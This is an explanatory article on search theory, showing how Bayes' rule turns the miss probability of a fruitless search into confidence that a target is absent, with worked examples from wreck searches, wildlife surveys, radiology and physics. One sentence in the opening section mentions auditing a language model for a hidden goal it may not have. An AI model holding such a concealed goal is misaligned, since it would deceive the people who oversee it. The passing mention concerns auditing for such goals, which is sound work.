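# How confidence that a search target is absent grows with search effort

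## What can an unsuccessful search say about a target that may not exist?

Search theory is the branch of operations research that studies how to divide limited effort among the places a target might be, and what to conclude when the search doesn't find it. The target can be a ship on the seabed, a book on a shelf, ore under a hillside or a fault in a machine. Often nobody knows beforehand whether there is anything to find. Weapons inspectors may be looking for an arsenal that does not exist, and an auditor may be probing a language model for a hidden goal that it does not have. A search that ends without finding the target, called a null result, does not prove that the target is absent, because the searcher may have missed it. It does make absence more likely, and a short calculation gives the size of the change.

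Suppose the prior probability of presence, p0, is 0.2. This is the probability, before the search, that the target exists in the search space. Suppose also that the search finds a present target 60% of the time, so the miss probability, M, is 0.4. The search finds nothing. We can work out how probable the target is now by counting the outcomes of 1,000 searches with these probabilities.

| | Search finds it | Search finds nothing | Total |
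|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Target absent | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

A null result puts the searcher somewhere in the middle column. The target is present in 80 of those 880 situations, so the posterior probability of presence, p, is 80/880, or about 9%. Confidence in absence, which is one minus the probability of presence, has gone from 80% to 91%. Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates probabilities before and after an observation, gives the same answer in one line:

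p = p0 M / (p0 M + 1 − p0) = 0.08 / 0.88

The numerator is the probability that the target is there and the search misses it. The denominator adds the probability that there is nothing to find, which gives 0.88, the probability before the search of a null result. The drop is moderate because a null result was so likely. A find had only a 12% chance of happening but would have raised the probability that the target is there to 1. Weighted by their probabilities, this large rise and the smaller fall balance exactly.

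The rule is simpler in odds, which are the probability of presence divided by the probability of absence. Before the search they were 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Afterwards they are 0.08/0.8, or 1 to 10. The null result multiplied them by 0.4, which is M, and it would have done so whatever the prior:

posterior odds = M × prior odds

The probability that the target exists after an unsuccessful search depends on the prior probability and on one number from the search. Someone who began at 50% ends at 29% after this search, and someone who began at 90% ends at 78%, so they still disagree even though they have the same evidence.

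### Lost targets and doubtful targets

Much of search theory was developed for targets that certainly exist. Samuelson, in *Search Theory*, a profile of the search analyst Lawrence Stone, recounts the hunts for a hydrogen bomb that fell into the sea off Spain in 1966, for the submarine Scorpion in 1968, and for a steamer that sank in 1857 with a cargo of Californian gold. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they drew the probability map that guided searchers in April 2011 to the wreck of an aircraft that had crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. They took it as certain that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position, and spread a probability of 1 over that circle. For each unsuccessful search, they multiplied the probability of every spot by the chance that the search would have missed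 a wreck there, then scaled the results so that they summed to 1 again. They credited the side-looking sonar with a 90% chance of detecting wreckage, so a spot it had covered kept a tenth of its probability before the scaling, which shifted probability to the unsearched spots. Because the total was always scaled back to 1, no number of failed searches could have lowered the probability that the wreck was somewhere in the circle.

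When a target may not exist, some of the prior probability is on its absence, and a failed search increases that probability. Suppose a ship has certainly sunk in a bay and is equally likely to be in the western or eastern half. Searchers cover both halves, with a 60% chance in each of finding the ship if it is there, and find nothing. Both halves lose the same proportion of their probability, so after rescaling each is still at 50%, and the searchers have learned only that they missed the ship. Now suppose that the ship may not have sunk at all, with a prior probability of 0.1 for each half and 0.8 for no wreck. After the same failed search, the probability is about 4.5% for each half and 91% for no wreck. This matches the result of the first example, except that the 9% is now split between two places.

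In the calculation, the target's absence counts as one more location, where the search has no chance of finding it. In *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, Chew (1973) considered an object "possibly hidden" in one of several locations, with a further "unsearchable" location that may hold it instead and a penalty for stopping without finding it. The penalty is included because the search may never succeed, so the searcher needs a rule for when to stop as well as a plan for where to look. Earlier work gave Chew an optimal search plan but not the best stopping rule. Tatsuno and Kisi modelled a search in which both the object's presence in the area and the sensor's effectiveness are uncertain.

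Prospecting also differs from searching for a lost ship in that several sites may hold ore. Morse's handbook chapter *Search Theory* (1974) gives each site its own probability of holding ore, and these probabilities need not add up to 1.

The prior usually rests on judgement, whether or not the target is known to exist. Stone and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat a crash 1,000 times to record where the aircraft comes down. Their own starting map combined three ways of estimating the crash site, with weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3 chosen after talking to the French investigators. Stone told Samuelson that Bernard Koopman, the mathematician who founded search theory, objected to subjective probabilities of this sort, though Stone thought the theory hard to apply without them. The objection is stronger when the target may not exist. A bad map delays the search for a real ship, but the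 eventual discovery shows where the map was wrong, whereas no discovery can correct the prior if there is no ship. Two people whose prior odds differ by a factor of ten will have posterior odds that differ by a factor of ten, however thorough the unsuccessful search.

### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Failing to find a sign of something lowers the probability that it exists whenever the sign was more likely to turn up if the thing existed than if it did not. This holds for any prior, provided that the searcher was not already certain. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses Bayes' rule to assess the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used the saying in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan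 used it about intelligent life on other planets. Stephens takes "absence of evidence" to mean having looked for a sign and failed to find it, and "evidence of absence" to mean an observation that lowers the probability that the thing exists. On that reading, the saying is false in the cases described above.

One of Stephens's examples is a cabin in the snow. If a visiting bear would probably leave tracks, then looking for tracks and seeing none is evidence that no bear came. But if a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, unmarked snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way. Someone who stays indoors and doesn't look also learns nothing, because they will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. The saying is right in these last two cases, and Stephens allows that it is also right as a point of logic, since failing to prove that something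 exists does not prove that it doesn't.

Stephens's argument shows which way belief should move but, as he says explicitly, not by how much. For a search that raises no false alarms, the odds rule gives the amount. After an unsuccessful search, the odds that the target is present are multiplied by M, the probability that the search would miss a present target. Starting from a prior of 0.2, a search with a miss probability of 0.95 lowers the probability of presence to 19.2%, a change too small to act on. A search with a miss probability of 0.05 lowers it to 1.2%. This probably explains much of the saying's appeal, since people tend to quote it about weak searches, whose null results are evidence of absence only in a technical sense. If the radio searches made so far would very probably have missed an inhabited planet, Sagan was strictly wrong but close to right in practice.

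Evidence of absence can also leave a target more likely to be present than absent. In the first example, the person who began with a 90% probability that the target was present had good evidence of absence and still ended at 78%.

The opposite mistake is to treat M as zero and rule out any area already searched. In June and July 2009, two ships listened for the underwater beacons on the Air France aircraft's flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone and colleagues put the chance of detecting a beacon within range at 77%, so they kept 23% of the weight, before scaling, on the area the ships had covered. The wreck was in that area, and tests on a recovered beacon suggest that neither beacon had worked after the crash. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a comment published with the paper, remarks that nobody would have found the wreck if the analysts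 had ruled the area out because ships had already searched it.

### False alarms

The zero in the table above, in the cell for finding an absent target, reflects the assumption that the search raises no false alarms. Under this assumption, a find is conclusive. The odds rule can also use M alone, because searching for an absent target always produces a null result.

If false alarms are possible, the factor becomes M divided by the probability of a null result when the target is absent. If the search in the first example also raised a false alarm in 10% of cases where the target was absent, a null result would multiply the odds by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and leave the probability of presence at 10% instead of 9%. Occasional false alarms therefore barely change what a null result implies, but frequent ones can make it uninformative. If the search raised an alarm 60% of the time whether or not the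 target was there, a null result would not change the odds.

Real searches produce false alarms, so the assumption is reasonable only where searchers check each candidate before counting it as a find. Morse describes a person scanning a bookcase for a particular title who glimpses a spine that looks right, sees on closer inspection that it isn't, and resumes scanning. The false alarm takes time but doesn't produce a false find. Morse therefore keeps his formulas and lowers the search rate to allow for the interruptions, though he concedes that nobody had analysed the effect in detail. A searcher may also look at the right book and mistakenly put it back. The chance of missing a present target in this way belongs in M.

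### The exponential detection law

So far M has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on how long the search goes on, and the usual assumption about this is the exponential detection law, also known as the random-search formula. It gives the probability that a search has found a present target after an amount of effort t:

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−λt)

The miss probability is then M = e^(−λt), where the detection rate λ is the chance, per small unit of effort, of finding a present target that is still unfound. The law comes from the Second World War. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the founding of the field to Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's antisubmarine research group during that war. The Navy needed to know how best to use its planes and ships to find enemy submarines.

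Morse reports that people looking for one book among many in random order follow the law fairly well, at an effective 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, a case of 1,500 books has a λ of 0.1 per minute, and it takes a little over nine minutes to reach the 60% chance of detection in the first example. Another nine minutes add only 24 percentage points, bringing the chance to 84%.

The law assumes that the rate stays constant: the searcher does not tire, and the target gets no easier or harder to see. It assumes that effort falls at random over the whole space, so that some shelves get several looks while others get none. And it assumes that the search has no memory. A present book that has escaped nine minutes of looking is exactly as likely to turn up in the tenth minute as it was in the first, because the searcher has not been crossing off shelves. (The searcher's belief that the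 book is there does fall meanwhile. λ is a chance given that the target is present.)

These conditions never hold exactly. Koopman originally assumed that the different portions of the searcher's path are placed independently of one another, which is impossible for anything that moves continuously, since a ship's position now limits where it can be a minute later. In *Modeling a Random Search*, Shubert (1975) modeled search along a line as a continuous random walk instead. He found that at first the probability of detection grows with the square root of time, whereas in Koopman's formula it grows in proportion to time.

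Morse keeps the law for practical reasons. An ideal searcher who swept the 1,500 books in order at the same rate would be certain to find a present book within ten minutes, while random scanning gives a 63% chance. But real sweeps stray from their planned lines, and in Morse's analysis random deflections soon bring an orderly pattern down to the exponential result. Random sweeps also did worse than every parallel pattern he compared them with at equal effort. The law therefore tends to underestimate the chance that an orderly search will find a present target, as long as λ is right. Morse notes that wartime radar planes swept only a half to a third of the width that the manufacturer claimed. When successive looks fail for a common reason, the law overestimates the chance of detection. The ships that listened for the Air France beacons could have kept listening over the wreck indefinitely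 without detecting it.

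## How does the probability of presence fall as search effort grows?

At any point in an unsuccessful search, the exponential detection law gives the probability that the search would have missed a target that was present, and Bayes' rule converts this into the searcher's probability that the target is present.

The formulas are shorter if effort is measured as coverage, z = λt, which is the detection rate multiplied by the effort. The earlier bookcase has a λ of 0.1 per minute, so ten minutes of scanning give a coverage of 1. At sea, coverage is a ratio of areas. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* defines it as the width that a searcher effectively sweeps, times the length of the track, divided by the size of the search area. A coverage of 1 would therefore be enough to sweep the whole area once if the tracks didn't overlap. To derive the exponential law, *The Theory of Search*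 divides the track into n short pieces that fall independently over the area. Each piece misses a present target with probability 1 − z/n, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − z/n)^n, which approaches e^(−z) as n grows.

### The formula and its odds form

With M = e^(−z), Bayes' rule gives the probability of presence after a null result at coverage z:

p(z) = p0 e^(−z) / (1 − p0 + p0 e^(−z))

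Searching reduces p0 e^(−z), the probability that the target is there and the search has missed it, but doesn't change 1 − p0, the prior probability that the target is absent. With a prior p0 of 50%, a coverage z of 2 reduces p0 e^(−z) from 0.5 to 0.068. The probability p that the target is there, given that the search hasn't found it, therefore falls to 0.068/(0.068 + 0.5), or 12%.

In odds, which a null result simply multiplies by M, this becomes:

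p(z) / (1 − p(z)) = [p0 / (1 − p0)] × e^(−z)

Natural logarithms turn the multiplication into a subtraction:

log-odds after the search = prior log-odds − z

Plotted against coverage, the log-odds fall in a straight line. Each unit of coverage takes 1 off them, which divides the odds by about 2.7, and the tenth unit does this as fully as the first. Measured this way, searching never becomes less informative. Confidence in absence behaves differently, as three priors show:

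| Coverage z | Confidence in absence, p0 = 0.2 | p0 = 0.5 | p0 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 91.6% | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 94.3% |

When the prior probability of presence is 0.5, the first unit of coverage adds 23 percentage points of confidence that the target is absent, and the fifth adds 1. When the prior is 0.9, the first five units add 13, 22, 24, 17 and 8 points, so the gain is largest for the third unit.

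All three columns follow parts of the same S-shaped curve, and the prior determines only where on it the search begins. A searcher who starts at 90% needs a coverage of about 2.2 to lower the probability of presence to 50%. After that, the probability falls just as it would for a searcher who started at 50%.

### Why returns diminish

The slope of the curve follows from the straight line. When p changes by a small amount, the log-odds change by that amount divided by p(1 − p). Since the log-odds fall by 1 per unit of coverage, p must fall by p(1 − p):

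dp/dz = −p(1 − p)

The same result follows from considering a small extra coverage dz. It finds the target with probability p dz, because the target has to be there and the search has to hit it. A find would raise the probability of presence from p to 1, a rise of 1 − p. As in the first example, the possible rise and fall must balance on average, so finding nothing lowers p by about p dz × (1 − p), the probability of a find multiplied by the rise it would cause.

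That product is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.99 the target is almost certainly there, but finding it would only confirm what the searcher already believed, whereas at p = 0.01 a find would overturn the searcher's belief but is very unlikely. The slope at both of these values is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of its value at p = 0.5. So if p starts above 0.5, it falls faster as the search continues until it reaches 0.5, then more slowly. If it starts below 0.5, its fall slows from the start.

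Further search can succeed only if the target is there, and each failure makes that less likely. Kishi and Tatsuno (1981), in *Adaptive Search and Stop with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, studied a searcher who gives up once the probability of presence falls to a chosen level γ. Under random search that probability falls steadily towards zero, so the searcher will eventually either find the target or reach γ. The chance of finding it first is (p0 − γ)/(1 − γ), whatever the quality of the sensor. A searcher who starts at 50% and plans to stop at 5% has a 47% chance of finding the target. One who continues from 5% to 1% has a 4% chance. The other 96% of the time, the extra search only lowers the probability of presence from 5% to 1%.

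Economists use the same equation for firms that try out a technology that may not work. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) surveys models in which a player pulls the lever of a slot machine that may be good or bad. In the simplest case, only a good machine pays out, at random times. Until the first payout, the player's belief p that the machine is good falls at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). A lone player quits when p reaches a threshold set by the costs and rewards of playing.

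Diminishing returns in confidence are not by themselves a reason to stop searching, though. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) model a researcher with several different projects, at most one of which can succeed. They find that if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until a project succeeds, even though that may never happen.

### Several separate searches

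Effort often comes in separate attempts, such as visits to a pond or tests of a sample. If each of n independent searches would find a present target with probability q, they all miss it with probability

M = (1 − q)^n

and the odds of presence shrink by the factor 1 − q each time. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, write the update after one failed try as p(1 − q)/(p(1 − q) + 1 − p), with λ in place of q, and apply it n times for n failures. The steps lie on the same S-curve as before, with each search worth a coverage of −ln(1 − q). Surveyors can use this to plan their visits: *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, a study of amphibians in southern France, calculates the number needed by dividing the desired change in log-odds by the change from one visit.

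When the searches differ in quality, M is the product of their separate miss probabilities, so their order doesn't change it. Suppose one search has a 30% chance of finding a present target and another has a 60% chance. Together they miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so if both find nothing, a prior of 50% falls to 22%. If the weaker search goes first, the probability of presence goes from 50% to 41% to 22%. If the stronger goes first, it goes from 50% to 29% to 22%. The stronger search lowers the probability by 21 points when it goes first and 19 when it goes second, although it multiplies the odds by 0.4 both times. Percentage points are therefore a poor measure of a search's contribution. Order can still matter for other reasons, since running the stronger search first may find a present target sooner.

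Waddle, Grear and colleagues (2020), in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, applied the discrete formula to a fungus that has killed large numbers of salamanders in Europe. They took 11,189 samples from amphibians at 594 sites in the United States and one in Mexico, and did not detect the fungus. In planning the survey, they assumed that a swab detects the fungus on 75% of infected animals and that one animal in ten carries it at an infected site. One swab then has a 7.5% chance of revealing that the site is infected, and swabbing 30 animals raises the chance to 1 − 0.925^30, or about 90%. If a site had an even chance of being infected beforehand, 30 clean swabs reduce the probability to about 9%. If only one animal in twenty carried the fungus, the same 30 clean swabs would reduce it only to 24%. Waddle and colleagues therefore say that their survey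 could not rule out a fungus that was widespread but rare within each population.

Their formula also shows that swabs are independent only if they come from different animals. At a site where a tenth of the animals are infected, the probability of missing the fungus is 0.856 after swabbing two different animals, but 0.906 after swabbing one animal twice, because the second swab cannot detect the fungus if that animal is uninfected.

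1 − M is the probability that a search would find a target that is present, but it is easily mistaken for confidence that the target is absent. Waddle and colleagues warn that the probability of missing a species that is present differs from the probability that an unseen species is present. *Using areas of known occupancy to identify sources of variation*, a study of raptor surveys, reports about a 21% chance of detecting a white-headed vulture on each visit to an occupied breeding territory, and gives 13 visits as the number needed for 95% confidence that the birds are absent. But 95% is the chance that 13 visits would detect a vulture that was there. Thirteen visits without a detection would lower the probability of occupancy to about 5% if it started at 50%, but only to 31% if it started at 90%.

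### Sweeps that never look twice

An exhaustive sweep covers each place once, and if it never overlooks a target, it misses a present one only when that target lies in the part still unsearched. After a fraction f of the space, M = 1 − f, and the probability of presence is

p = p0(1 − f) / (1 − p0 f)

For the same amount of searching, f in the sweep corresponds to z in the random search. From a prior of 50%, the probability of presence falls as follows:

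| Searching done (f or z) | Exhaustive sweep | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 20.0% | 32.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 26.9% |

A random search and a sweep differ little at first, because the random searcher has few old places to revisit. Later, the random searcher spends more time revisiting old places, while the sweep continues through the places that remain.

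Most organised searches fall between the two columns. The U.S. Coast Guard treats the perfect sweep as the upper bound on what parallel tracks can achieve and random search as the lower. If a sensor has twice the range of the perfect sweep's sensor on each side but detects only half of the objects it passes, the search has a 75% chance of success at a coverage of 1. Finding nothing would then lower a 50% prior probability of presence to 20%. Systematic errors can push a search outside these bounds, for instance when searchers fly a pattern designed for a stationary object to look for a drifting one.

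Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, give the example of a lost letter that has an 80% probability of being in one of a desk's eight drawers. After one empty drawer, the probability that it is in the desk is 78%, after four it is 67%, and after seven it is 33%. The probability that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% before the search to 11%, 17% and 33% at the same points. One student correctly reasoned that the letter is equally likely to be in any of ten places, eight of them drawers and two elsewhere, and that each empty drawer eliminates one place. After seven empty drawers, three places are left, and one of them is in the desk.

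If someone instead opened drawers at random, forgetting which were empty, there would still be a 58% probability that the letter was in the desk after eight looks. The chance of finding it on the next look would have dropped from 10% at the start to 7%.

People find it hard to see that the overall probability falls while the chance of immediate success rises. Falk and colleagues tested 61 students on the desk problem and a similar one about a late bus. Thirty-five gave answers in which the overall probability fell and 27 gave answers in which the chance of immediate success rose, but only 12 did both. None gave fully correct numbers. Many kept the overall probability at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others subtracted ten points per drawer, which leaves 10% after seven drawers instead of 33% and so makes the searcher too sure that the letter is elsewhere. When the researchers redrew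 the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group solved the problem, but nobody in that group then solved the bus problem.

Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, describes a "law of increasing returns" for a sweep: the more of the space a searcher has already covered, the more the next portion lowers the probability of presence. The effect is extreme for high priors. To bring the probability below 5%, a searcher must cover 53% of the space if the prior is 10%, 95% if it is 50%, and 99.4% if it is 90%.

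Increasing returns depend on the sweep overlooking nothing. Fanshawe calculates that if the searcher fails to recognise just 1% of targets, a complete sweep from a prior of 99% leaves the probability of presence at about 50% instead of zero. If the searcher sweeps again, each complete sweep acts as one of the separate searches described above. If every sweep independently misses a quarter of present targets, a prior of 50% falls to 20%, then 6%, then 1.5%. Returns can increase within a single sweep but eventually diminish from one sweep to the next, as in random search.

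### How a searcher's prior affects the search

If people give up once presence seems unlikely enough, those who expect to find something should search for longer. Fanshawe tested this idea on two studies by Reed and colleagues, published in 2011 and 2014, in which 22 experienced radiologists examined 30 chest X-rays for signs of lung disease. Half of the X-rays were abnormal, but the researchers told the radiologists to expect 30%, 50% or 73% in different sessions. Fanshawe used only the search times for normal X-rays, because finding disease in an abnormal one could end the search early.

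| Stated share of abnormal images | Time per image, 2011 | Estimated share searched | Time per image, 2014 | Estimated share searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.3 s | 56% | 8.5 s | 45% |
| 50% | 14.9 s | 81% | 14.5 s | 77% |
| 73% | 17.1 s | 93% | 18.3 s | 97% |

The times were measured, but the shares were inferred from a model. Fanshawe assumed that radiologists sweep each image at a constant speed without overlooking anything, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and stop at the same probability of presence regardless of the stated prior. Under these assumptions, they stopped when the probability of presence was a little under 20%.

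In each study, the times at 30% and 50% determine both the radiologists' speed and their stopping point in the sweep model, so only the time at 73% tests it. For the 2011 study the model predicts 17.1 seconds, which is what Reed and colleagues observed. For 2014 it predicts about 17.4 seconds, and the radiologists took 18.3. Random search with a fixed stopping point fits worse. It implies that the time should rise more between 50% and 73% than between 30% and 50%, because the log-odds do, but in both studies it rose less. This favours the sweep model, though two test points are very little evidence, and Fanshawe says the times cannot show whether radiologists reason in a Bayesian way at all.

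If the model is roughly right, a low prior leads searchers to miss more targets, and the final probability of presence does not show this. Radiologists who expected 30% of images to be abnormal stopped at about the same probability of presence as those who expected 50%, but they had adequately searched only about half of each normal image. A search that ended there would have missed about half of the lesions present.

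## How much more effort takes moderate confidence to high confidence?

The radiologists in Fanshawe's model stopped searching once disease seemed unlikely enough. A searcher who sets such a threshold in advance can calculate how much effort it will take to reach it. The effort needed to become moderately confident that the target is absent depends largely on the prior, but the additional effort needed to go from moderate to high confidence is the same whatever the prior.

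### The budget for a chosen level of confidence

Let γ be the probability of presence at which the searcher will stop, so that γ = 0.01 means stopping with 99% confidence in absence. The log-odds of presence start at ln[p0/(1 − p0)] and fall by 1 for each unit of coverage. The coverage needed is therefore the distance from the prior log-odds to the log-odds at γ:

z = ln[p0(1 − γ) / (γ(1 − p0))]

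With a prior of 0.2 and a stopping point of 0.01, the odds have to fall from 1:4 to 1:99, a factor of 24.75. The coverage needed, z, is the natural logarithm of that factor, 3.21. Dividing the coverage by the detection rate gives the stopping time, T = z/λ. Someone scanning the earlier bookcase, where λ is 0.1 per minute, would have to look for 32 minutes without finding the book.

Kishi and Tatsuno mainly study sensors of uncertain quality, but they give this stopping time for the special case where the searcher knows exactly how good the sensor is. They start from the condition that the miss probability M must fall to γ(1 − p0)/(p0(1 − γ)). This condition follows from Bayes' rule alone, so it applies to any search without false alarms. In the example, M must fall to 0.04, so the search needs a 96% chance of finding a target that is present.

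When effort comes in separate visits, the number needed is z divided by the coverage of one visit, −ln(1 − q). In *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, Wintle, Walshe and colleagues apply this to a tree frog that breeds in forest streams in eastern Australia. At an occupied site, a night search detects the frog about 56% of the time, and an automatic recorder picks up its calls about 35% of the time. A night search therefore has a coverage of 0.82, and a night of recording has a coverage of 0.43. At the most suitable sites, large streams with palms, 95% confidence in absence takes about nine fruitless searches or 18 fruitless recordings.

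### From 80% to 99.9%

A searcher with a prior of 0.2 begins with 80% confidence in absence. Higher levels cost the following:

| Confidence in absence | Total coverage | Added coverage | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.56 | 1.56 | 15 |
| 99% | 3.21 | 1.65 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 5.52 | 2.31 | 0.9 |
| 99.99% | 7.82 | 2.30 | 0.09 |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes slightly more searching than going from 80% to 95%, but adds 4 percentage points instead of 15. At the bookcase, the first three steps take about 16, 17 and 23 minutes.

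The later steps achieve more than the gains in percentage points suggest. With this prior, a target is present in 200 of every 1,000 searches. Searchers who stop at 95% confidence miss 42 of these targets, those who stop at 99% miss 8, and those who stop at 99.9% miss about 1.

Beyond 99% confidence, each tenfold cut in the probability of presence takes almost the same additional coverage. A coverage of z divides the odds of presence by e^z, so dividing them by ten takes a coverage of ln 10, or 2.30. The step from 99% to 99.9% takes slightly more because it reduces the odds from 1/99 to 1/999, a factor of 10.09. At higher confidence levels, the odds and the probability are so close that the difference is negligible.

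Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Alan Turing called this factor of ten a ban, after the town of Banbury, where printers produced the sheets on which his fellow codebreakers recorded evidence. Turing measured evidence by the logarithm of the factor by which it changed the odds. A factor of e was a natural ban, so a null result at a coverage of 1 is one natural ban of evidence for absence. Good thought that a tenth of a ban, or perhaps half of that, was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive directly. A tenth of a ban takes a coverage of 0.23, or a little over two minutes at the bookcase.

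In theory, then, extreme confidence takes relatively little extra effort. A coverage of 12.4 lowers the probability of presence from 0.2 to one in a million, and this is less than four times the coverage that lowers it to one in a hundred. But M would have to be about 4 in a million, and few real searches can be that reliable. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensor was broken throughout would keep M above 0.001.

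Each additional percentage point of confidence takes more effort than the last in a random search, but less in an exhaustive sweep that overlooks nothing. Such a sweep reaches 95% confidence after covering 79% of the space, 99% after another 17% and 99.9% after another 3.6%. Searchers who want high confidence therefore have the most to gain from keeping a record of where they have looked.

The level of confidence needed depends on the consequences of a mistake. Wintle and colleagues regard the choice of γ as a social and political judgement about the harm of wrongly declaring a species absent, which could be the loss of an endangered animal or the spread of a pest. Other models, such as the one in Tatsuno and Kisi's *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (1982), compare costs and benefits instead of using a fixed threshold.

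### How the prior changes the budget

| Prior probability of presence | Coverage for 95% confidence | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.65 | 3.96 |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | 3.21 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 2.94 | 4.60 | 6.91 |
| 0.8 | 4.33 | 5.98 | 8.29 |

In every row, reaching 99% confidence takes 1.65 more coverage than reaching 95%, and reaching 99.9% takes a further 2.31. A searcher who starts with a prior probability of 0.2 that the target is present will be down to 0.05 after searching without success to a coverage of 1.56, and from then on needs the same additional coverage as a searcher who started at 0.05. The relative increase is larger when the prior is lower. Going from 95% to 99% roughly doubles the total coverage needed from a prior of 0.2, but adds only 38% from a prior of 0.8.

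The required effort depends on the logarithm of the prior odds, so large differences in opinion lead to only moderate differences in effort. The prior odds at 0.8 are 76 times those at 0.05, but reaching 99% confidence takes only 3.6 times as much searching. A tenfold error in the prior odds changes the required effort by 2.30, the same amount needed to reduce the final odds tenfold.

The choice of prior affects the conclusion more than it affects the search effort needed. Suppose a searcher assumes a prior probability of 0.2 that the target is present, stops at a coverage of 3.21 and reports 99% confidence that it is absent. If 0.8 would have been the better prior, the probability that the target is present is 14%.

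When the prior is in doubt, one option is to set it at 0.5. Wintle and colleagues object that this wastes effort. In their example, historical records place a species at 10% of the sites in a region, and each survey has a 30% chance of detecting it where it is present. With a prior of 0.1, seven surveys without a detection give 99% confidence that the species is absent from a site, while a prior of 0.5 requires 13. The surveyors could have spent the extra six visits elsewhere. Wintle and colleagues found no published ecological survey whose planners had used the expected occupancy rate to decide how much effort was enough. At a site that suits the species very well, a prior of 0.5 would instead end the surveys too soon.

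### What people with different priors can agree on

People with different priors will still disagree after the same null result, but they can agree on the miss probability if they agree about how the search works. If a search finds nothing at a coverage of 3.21, the miss probability M is 0.04. A prior probability of presence of 5% then falls to 0.2%, 20% falls to 1%, 50% to 3.9% and 80% to 14%.

Readers can't work out a search's miss probability from the final confidence figure alone. Someone who initially thought there was a 5% chance that the target was present can report 99% confidence that it is absent after a search that would have missed one present target in five, but starting from 80% requires a search that would have missed only one in 400. A more useful report would say that the search had a 96% chance of finding the target if it was there, and that it found nothing. Readers can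 then apply their own priors, and anyone who repeats the search independently can multiply the two miss probabilities.

Astone and D'Agostini (1999), in *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, wanted to report searches for gravitational wave bursts in a way that did not depend on whether the experimenters believed they had found any. D'Agostini's *Confidence limits* explains their solution, which is to publish, for every possible rate of bursts, the probability of the data at that rate divided by the probability of the same data if there are no bursts. If the detectors register no candidate events, this ratio is e^(−rT) for a rate r and an observation time T, which has the same form as the miss probability of a random search. After a month without candidates, the ratio is 0.05 for a rate of three bursts a month, so the odds of that rate against no bursts fall twentyfold. For a rate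 of one burst in ten months, the ratio is 0.90, so the odds barely change.

*Confidence limits* also criticises the usual practice of quoting an upper limit "at 95% confidence", because readers take this for a 95% probability. D'Agostini imagines a very short experiment at the LEP particle collider that sees no Higgs particles and no organic molecules. The standard calculation gives the same 95% limit for both, though no physicist would be equally confident about the two. D'Agostini prefers to quote the rate at which the ratio falls to 0.05 and call it a "standard sensitivity bound", which readers would not mistake for a degree of belief.

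Expert witnesses in England and Wales have similar instructions. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, but not necessarily "None of the material was present." An expert who weighs two competing accounts should state how much more probable the observations would be under one than under the other. The court decides which account is more likely to be true, because that also depends on evidence the expert may not have.

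### The chance of finding the target before stopping

A search with a stopping point can end in two ways. If it finds the target, the probability of presence becomes 1. If it doesn't, the searcher continues until that probability has fallen to γ. Let w be the chance of a find. The average of the two final values, weighted by their chances, must equal the prior:

w + (1 − w)γ = p0

Solving for w gives the formula that Kishi and Tatsuno use:

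w = (p0 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The balance between possible rises and falls in confidence, which earlier gave the slope of the curve, also holds over the whole search. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*. Thinking about possible results provides no new information, so the average of the probabilities one might end up with must equal the probability one has now. They show that this is true for any number of future observations. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale and compare it to a gambler's money in a fair game.

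With a prior of 0.2 and a stopping point of 0.01, w is 0.19/0.99, or 19.2%. Counting cases confirms this. Of 1,000 searches, 192 find a target and 808 stop without one. The target is present in 8 of those 808, which is the 1% the searcher was aiming for.

The detection rate λ does not appear in the formula because the searcher adjusts the stopping time T to it. With a sensor half as good, λ halves and T doubles, so λT and the miss probability stay the same. As Kishi and Tatsuno point out, the formula still holds when λ is uncertain, if the searcher averages over its possible values when updating. But if the searcher has to stop at a fixed time T, whatever the probability of presence is by then, the chance of a find is p0(1 − e^(−λT)), and a better sensor raises it.

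When effort is measured in whole visits, the last visit usually takes the probability of presence a little below γ. The formula still works with the value reached in place of γ.

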